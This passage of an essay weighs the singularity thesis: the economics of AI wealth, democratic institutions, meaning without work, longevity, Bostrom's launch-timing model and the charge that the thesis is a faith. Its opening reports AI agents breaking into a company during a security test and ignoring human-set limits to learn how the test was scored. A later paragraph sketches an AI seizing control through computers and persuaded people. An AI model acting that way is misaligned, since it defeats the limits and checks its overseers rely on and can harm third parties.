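Current AI systems already do things their makers don't want. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR investigated and judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. They weren't trying to harm anyone, but to do better at their task they ignored limits that people had set. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about this kind of behaviour in much more powerful systems.

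Kurzweil has the least convincing answer. When an interviewer asked him twice in March 2025 whether we might lose control, he said that AI made fewer factual mistakes than before and that technology had done more good than harm. But a more accurate AI could still have the wrong goals. He also said that AI would become part of us. But he expects machines to surpass us around 2029 and doesn't expect us to connect our brains to them until the 2030s, perhaps late in the decade, so for years they would be more intelligent than us and still separate from us.

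### Who would get the wealth

If AI did what its owners wanted, a dictator's AI would do what the dictator wanted. Solving the alignment problem would therefore make it more important who controlled the AI.

Most people now get their share of what the economy produces by working. Employers can't produce much without workers, so they have to pay them, and workers who want more can strike. Amodei thinks people could keep working for some time even after AI surpassed them at everything, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, since every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on law. Similarly, AI would leave some work to people while computing power was scarce.

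This argument shows that people could find work, but not that they could live on it. If a machine can do a job for $1 an hour, nobody will pay a person $5 to do it. Amodei accepts that AI will eventually become so cheap that our present economic system no longer makes sense. He suggests a universal basic income might be part of the answer, and that AI systems might also run the economy and give people resources according to values that ultimately came from humans. He admits that nobody has yet worked out a good replacement.

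Musk proposes that the federal government send everyone large cheques. NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"* reports his argument that this wouldn't cause inflation, because robots would produce goods faster than the government created money. When a user asked who would get the penthouse if everybody had a billion dollars, Musk replied that everyone could have one, because output would be "several orders of magnitude" higher. If he means a thousandfold, reaching it in twenty years would require the economy to grow by 41 per cent a year. Even then, not everyone could have the same view of Central Park, however many luxurious flats robots built.

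A more serious problem is that people who live on cheques can't strike. Another user asked how long it would be before someone used the payments to control people. Governments depend on their citizens for taxes and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Governments that get most of their money from oil have less reason to, and many treat their people badly. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine warned of a similar "intelligence curse" in countries whose wealth comes from AI. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests people should settle how to share the wealth from AI while employers and governments still need them.

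Some of the people who stand to gain most have promised to share their wealth. A second Fortune article (2026) reports that Amodei believes the wealthy are obliged to help people who lose their livelihoods to AI, and that all of Anthropic's co-founders have committed to giving away 80 per cent of their wealth. This is generous, but the donors would still decide who got the money.

American cheques also wouldn't help people in other countries. Amodei notes that output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He hopes AI will let poor countries at least pass the level of today's rich ones. To reach the American level in ten years, output per person in sub-Saharan Africa would have to grow by about 44 per cent a year. He is much less confident about this than about curing diseases, and says that leaving poor countries behind would be a terrible moral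 failure.

### Whether institutions would hold

A plan to share wealth through cheques works only as long as the government keeps sending them. Amodei sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he thinks it will favour health. Better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats in particular.

AI could also remove an old check on power. Rulers need soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, but AI could let rulers replace them with robots that always obey. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

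Amodei's coalition of democracies is meant to prevent the worst of this. It would offer other countries the benefits of AI if they stopped competing with it. But a coalition strong enough to impose good terms on the rest of the world could also impose bad ones, and a single election might change its aims. The strategy also requires democracies to develop AI quickly, which leaves less time to make it safe. Two years later, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Even in his most hopeful essay, he wrote that the triumph of liberal democracy was "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

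He does think AI could improve democracies that survive. For example, it could help people get benefits they are entitled to and make legal decisions more consistent. These gains are plausible, but they require a government that already wants to treat its citizens fairly.

### Purpose without work

Suppose the machines are safe and everyone is rich. Kurzweil thinks that our main struggle will then be for purpose and meaning.

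Amodei is not very worried. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them. He enjoys cycling up a mountain even though other people can do it faster. Retired people also show that life without paid work can be good, though most of them can look back on a career or on children they raised.

Bostrom thinks losing our jobs is the easier part of the problem. *Deep Utopia* (Hammerton, 2024), a review of Bostrom's book, explains his distinction between "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the paid work, and "deep redundancy", in which they do almost everything better. Bostrom thinks we could deal with the first by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. The second would affect those activities too. You wouldn't need to exercise, because tiny robots could keep you fit while you slept, or to study, because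 a machine could put knowledge into your brain. A father who taught his daughter to read might be giving her a worse education than a machine would.

Bostrom suggests several ways people could still have purpose. AI could set us difficult challenges that fully used our abilities. A friend could also ask for something only you can give, such as your company at her wedding. Altman similarly expects people to go on caring about one another much more than about machines. This would preserve a good deal of purpose, since much of what we do for our families matters to them partly because we are the ones who do it.

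This might still fall short under the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning, which requires a meaningful life to produce something of value. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it against rival theories, or show how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. Agatonović (2025) raises the related worry that work has traditionally been one of the ways people realize themselves.

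A reviewer in Arena Magazine raises a different objection, calling it a fantasy that humans could rule a solved universe while keeping the desires they evolved on the savannah. If we could change our desires at will, we could make ourselves content without any purpose, a prospect many people would find worse than boredom.

### Whether people want to live much longer

Much of the promised good is longer life. If your chance of dying stayed at one in a thousand every year, roughly that of a young American adult, you would live for another thousand years on average.

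Many people say they don't want to live far longer than people do now. Kurzweil answers that 50-year-olds who don't want to live past 90 are imagining themselves frail, and that when they reach 90 they want to see tomorrow. He is right that people often object to decline rather than to long life itself, but wanting to keep living at 90 doesn't show that someone would still want to at 900.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that you wouldn't want to live forever. He discussed a character in a play who is 342 years old because she took an elixir. Everything that could happen to a person like her has already happened, and she is bored. She might have avoided boredom if her character had kept changing, but Williams doubted that the person enjoying the later centuries would then be her in any sense she cared about. Others reply that people don't tire of good music, food and friendship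 if they leave enough time between them. People also change a lot between 10 and 70 without regretting that they lived to 70. Anyone who did get bored could stop taking the life-extending treatment, so Williams's argument is a reason not to force long life on people, but only a weak reason to deny it to those who want it.

The effects on other people are harder to dismiss. Death is one of the few reliable ways dictators lose power, and young people get many of their opportunities when older ones leave. Shorter terms of office could solve part of this problem in a democracy, but they wouldn't remove a dictator. Doubling the lifespan would give people time to adjust their laws and habits, while Kurzweil's thousand years would be a much greater risk.

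### If the fourth claim is false

The most extreme hopes and fears both depend on the first four claims. If a machine can't quickly turn intelligence into new technology, it won't cure ageing in the 2030s or kill everyone with a weapon nobody has thought of.

Optimistic predictions about AI depend less on an intelligence explosion than pessimistic ones do. Kurzweil said in 2024 that he expected exponential growth rather than a sudden takeoff, and Amodei thinks that experiments and other physical limits will eventually matter more than AI's self-improvement. A slower rise might make a good outcome more likely, since people would have more time to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares could also be right without an explosion, but their argument that we get only one try is strongest if an explosion happens.

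Someone who accepts the first three claims but rejects the fourth should expect very clever machines in a world that changes slowly. New drugs would arrive one at a time, after years of trials. Incomes would grow only a little faster than before, as in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario. Some people would lose their jobs long before robots could make everything cheap, so governments would have to support them without the enormous wealth Musk predicts. Surveillance, fraud and cyberattacks would get worse, because they need little beyond software.

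This person can't rule out catastrophe. An AI might seize control through computers and the people it could persuade or pay, without first transforming the economy. But it would have to rely on human workers and existing factories for much longer, which would give people more chances to stop it.

She should also ignore Musk's advice about retirement. If she saves and he is right, she will have lost little, because almost everything will be free. If she stops saving and he is wrong, she will be poor when she is old.

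## Why the thesis moves people, and whether it works as a faith

The singularity thesis has led people to leave good jobs, start companies and march through London. They believe that the outcome will affect everyone alive and perhaps everyone who ever lives, that it will be settled within years, and that a few people can still change it. Most of the motive depends on holding all three beliefs. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but people don't change careers over it. Similarly, someone who expected superintelligence in 300 years could leave the problem to her descendants, and someone who thought nobody could influence it would have little reason to act.

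### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the stakes. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settling them. If computers powered by those stars ran simulated human minds instead, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

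Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can speed up or delay technology only by years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of it. His conclusion spread so widely that, according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use his phrase to mean the loss from extinction rather than the loss from delay.

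The argument counts people who may never exist, and many philosophers think we have a duty to make people happy but not to create more of them. Bostrom also considered this "person-affecting" view. On that view, extinction is bad because it would take about 40 years of life from everyone alive, which is terrible but comparable to poverty and disease. But he added that a singularity might come soon enough for some people now alive to live extremely long lives, and he thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. Those people would have a reason to want speed as well as safety, because the technology would have to arrive before they died.

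### The case for hurrying

Marc Andreessen uses a simple version of this reasoning when he claims that delaying AI causes deaths. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes him saying that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. But he doesn't ask how much danger those cures would justify.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does ask, and considers only people alive today. He thinks developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day anyway. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it raises life expectancy when

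(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 per cent.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If safety research reduces the danger over time, it may be better to wait. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present yearly death rate (which he sets at 1/40); m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400); and r is how fast safety work shrinks the risk. The table applies his formula to a starting risk of 50 per cent.

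| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting isn't worth the deaths when safety work is very slow, because the delay adds too little safety, and only a short wait is needed when the work is very fast.

The model probably exaggerates the harm of waiting. It uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the first few years. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real rate is under 0.8 per cent, because most people aren't old. With a lower death rate at the start, the best waits would be longer than those in the table. The best waits also usually get longer when Bostrom assumes that people care less about distant years, or are reluctant to gamble the years they have for a chance of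 many more.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first such system exists, when researchers can test the real thing. He advises developing the ability quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conflicts with Andreessen, who wants no slowing at all, and with PauseAI, which wants to stop now. Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to armies or secret laboratories, or by becoming permanent. He worries less about a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up, but he notes that any lead today is only a few months.

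Bostrom doesn't claim that this settles what to do. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that there are other important factors and that the planned analysis of extinction risk "might never get done". In what appears to be his own reply in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he adds that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered.

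The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks Bostrom can't escape responsibility so easily, because he chose to publish this half of the analysis first. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient decides about her own operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on eight billion people, and Haggstrom thinks it should first get the agreement of a solid majority of them.

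Consent matters more because people's interests differ. Bostrom himself says the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly found that selfish people who value their survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. A chief executive of 70 might sincerely accept a risk that a 20-year-old would refuse. An accelerationist can answer that a ban also imposes death on people who haven't agreed to it, from diseases that AI might have cured. That is true, but they would have died of those diseases without AI, whereas a failed launch would kill people who might have lived another 60 years.

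### A sum with invented numbers

How much any of this should move you depends on how likely the thesis is. Suppose you give the first claim a probability of 0.8. If it is true, you give the second 0.7, and you then give the third, fourth and fifth 0.5 each, always assuming that the earlier ones are true. These numbers are invented to show how the sum works. The chance that all five claims are true is

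0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.07

or 7 per cent. If the third claim turns out to be unnecessary, because machines can transform the world without an intelligence explosion, you can leave it out and the answer doubles to 14 per cent. This assumes that the transformation is just as likely without an explosion. If its chance were only 0.3 in that case, the total would be about 11 per cent.

The whole thesis has a 7 per cent chance of being true on these numbers, but a lot could still happen if it is false. There is another 7 per cent chance that the first four claims are true and the outcome is bad. The chance that machines go far beyond human ability, whatever happens next, is 56 per cent. Few people would board a plane with a 7 per cent chance of crashing, so someone who thinks the thesis is probably false can still have good reason to act on it.

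Calculations like this can easily come out too low if the claims are divided into more steps. A claim with a probability of 0.5 could be split into two steps of about 0.71 each, but people who are unsure of a step tend to choose a number closer to 0.5. If you split each of the last three claims into two steps and gave every step 0.6, the result would fall from 7 per cent to less than 3, even though you had learned nothing new about AI.

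Another way is to forget that a step can happen by more than one route. Luuk sets out six conditions for a superintelligent AI to gain overwhelming power quickly. One is that it has enough knowledge, which it could either have from the start or acquire fast. If the first route had a 30 per cent chance, and the second had a 40 per cent chance when the first failed, the AI would have a 58 per cent chance of meeting this condition. A critic who considered only the first route would estimate 30 per cent.

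People also tend to judge each step separately, even though success at one should often make them more confident about the next. If human-level AI arrived in 2028, it would show that progress had been faster than many experts expected, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely.

Chains can also mislead in the other direction, because a detailed story feels more probable than a vague one. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break gave a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason. That can't be right, because a break that follows an invasion is still a break. A month-by-month scenario such as *AI 2027* can have the same effect. Each step follows plausibly from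 the one before, and readers can easily overlook how many steps have to happen on time.

### Tiny chances of enormous values

If the stakes are big enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost anything. Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting the risk of human extinction by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. One millionth of a percentage point is 10^−8, so if the future could contain 10^16 people, the cut saves 10^8 of them on average, or a hundred million. Someone who took this literally might kill a million people today to reduce the risk by an amount too small to measure.

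Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to create a trillion happy lives by magic if you hand it over. You don't believe him, but if he keeps raising the number, the expected value of his offer eventually exceeds the value of your wallet. Most of us would keep the wallet anyway, and a theory that required us to give it up would be flawed.

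Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that people who worry about AI aren't in this position, because they think superintelligence is likely and will come soon, so they don't need astronomical numbers. Philosophers who discuss Pascal's mugging mostly treat it as a paradox to solve, not as advice. This is a good reply about the size of the danger. If there is a 7 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone now alive, that is plenty of reason to care, even if you ignore the rest of the supercluster.

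It works less well for the belief that a few people can change the result. Even if the danger is large, a single volunteer's effect on it may be tiny. If she cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion, she saves an average of eight of the eight billion people alive, which would be a great deal of good for a few weekends of work. But she can't measure an effect that small, and she may not know whether it helps or harms. MIRI's founders, for example, once worked to bring superintelligence closer, and OpenAI's founders gave Google a competitor to race against. Both groups took the stakes seriously, and they may well have made the danger worse.

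### The charge that it is a religion

According to the singularity thesis, a greater intelligence is coming, it may grant eternal life, and we have to prepare. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both kinds of writer are unhappy with the world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and think people will need new bodies to live there. St Paul promised bodies that don't decay, and Moravec promised minds that run on computers. Geraci also argued that such promises helped bring prestige and money to robotics and AI research.

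These parallels help explain why the books appeal to people who would never go to church, but they don't tell us whether the predictions are true. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* describes how apocalyptic stories usually move from a time of suffering to a threat to human survival, a last-minute rescue and then utopia. One of its examples of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for the Earth, their warnings would fit the same pattern, and we would still want to listen to them.

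The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue more broadly that seven ideas motivate much of the effort to build AGI, and that the values behind them go back to Anglo-American eugenics. They invented the word "TESCREAL" for these ideas, which are transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism resembles Extropianism, effective altruists try to do the most good with the money and time they have, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, introduces their argument.

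Part of their evidence is that Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. They also point out that the same people and donors appear in one movement after another, as Yudkowsky did among the Extropians, singularitarians and rationalists. Torres, a former longtermist, calls the result "a new, secular religion" in which people build heaven themselves.

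Brennan agrees that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen reach opposite conclusions about AI, but both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread to the stars. An outsider can easily miss these assumptions because neither side argues about them. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also thinks "religion" is too broad a word for people who look for meaning in improving this world, as atheists have done for generations.

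The evidence about eugenics is a good reason to ask who would decide which human traits to "enhance". It is much weaker evidence about most of today's AI researchers, who may never have read Huxley, and it has no bearing on whether AI can improve itself.

Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, combines the charge of ideology with factual arguments. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes a belief in salvation through technology that reduces every problem to a technical one, suits people who profit from endless growth, and offers an escape from ordinary limits, including death. He also argues that many of the promises are physically unrealistic. Mars, for example, has poisonous soil and hardly any air, and exponential trends always end. This is a better criticism because it gives believers something definite to answer, but the difficulty of living on Mars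 doesn't rule out machines surpassing us on Earth.

### What the charge leaves open

Where a belief comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in the early 1930s that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. In the 1960s astronomers found evidence for the theory in the faint radiation that an early hot universe should have left behind.

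Parts of the singularity thesis can be tested in the same way. METR, for example, is trying to measure whether AI is speeding up its own improvement. Other parts are much harder to test. Nobody can check the claim that life after the singularity will be beyond our understanding until the singularity happens, and perhaps not even then.

Believers also point out that many of them dread the singularity, and that people seldom comfort themselves by inventing a religion in which everyone dies. This counts against the idea that people believe in superintelligence only because they want to live forever. But the argument is limited, since religions have often frightened people, and many who expect extinction still hope for a paradise if someone solves alignment first.

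Believers sometimes accuse one another of sounding religious. Haggstrom quotes Dario Amodei's complaint that some people who warn of doom use "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Haggstrom asks how anyone could discuss Amodei's own "country of geniuses in a datacenter" without sounding like science fiction.

### Who gains from believing it

A company that says it is about to build superintelligence can raise more money than one that sells a good chatbot. Warnings of catastrophe can also help a company, because they imply that its product is powerful. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that talk of extinction distracts people from job losses, surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few firms. He adds that it lets those firms present themselves as the only ones that can be trusted with safety, which may protect them from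 competition law.

He is right that these harms deserve attention now, but his case that the danger is imaginary has weakened. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed any sign of accelerating self-improvement, a year before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up. One of his charts shows gains on a well-known test shrinking from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose sharply. The test has a maximum score of 100, so the gains had to shrink as the models approached it. METR's finding undercuts his argument from the lack of observed signs, but it doesn't prove him wrong about an explosion, since people still direct most of the research.

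Commercial motives also can't explain where the fear came from. Good raised the possibility of extermination in 1959 and Vinge that of extinction in 1993, when neither had an AI product to sell. MIRI asks governments to shut down the whole industry, which is hard to explain as promotion. Money is still a reason to be careful with claims that only a company can check, especially in the months before it sells shares. Other motives may be just as strong. Haggstrom suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than profit does, though nobody but Amodei can verify that.

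Sceptics have motives too. Yann LeCun is building a rival kind of AI, so he gains if investors lose confidence in language models. Researchers who study present harms compete with those who study extinction for grants and attention. Critics of the thesis sell books, as its advocates do. And most of us would like to believe that our skills will still be worth something in ten years, so we like hearing that the thesis is hype. Everyone in this debate has motives, and they don't show that either side is wrong.

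### How to recognize a faith

A better test is how people respond when the evidence goes against them. Someone holds the thesis as a faith if, when a predicted date passes, they choose another without losing confidence or explaining what went wrong. Another sign is that they treat every observation as support, taking fast progress to show that the singularity is near and slow progress to show that it will catch us by surprise.

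Some of what enthusiasts write fails this test. Andreessen claims that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation spirals continuously upward without end. Fortune (2023) pointed out that, apart from the disruption of Covid, he didn't mention the market crashes of the past few hundred years. Kurzweil put longevity escape velocity in 2030 in one place and 2032 in another, with no apparent loss of confidence in it.

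But Kurzweil has also put his belief to a public test, which a pure believer would avoid. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They agreed on detailed rules in advance, and the winner gives the $20,000 stakes to charity. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world by 2030. Caplan paid him $100 at once, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings later if he was right. If he is wrong, Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

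Forecasters can also damage their reputations by being wrong. After METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had underestimated how much AI was speeding up research, and it changed its forecast. This mistake was fairly easy to admit because the forecast had been too cautious. Admitting a mistake will be harder if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher.

Sceptics should face the same test. A person who said that no machine could do original mathematics, and who now says that mathematics never required real intelligence, has changed her standard after the fact, as prophets do when they move the date of a prophecy. She could avoid this by writing down today what an AI would have to do by 2030 to change her mind.
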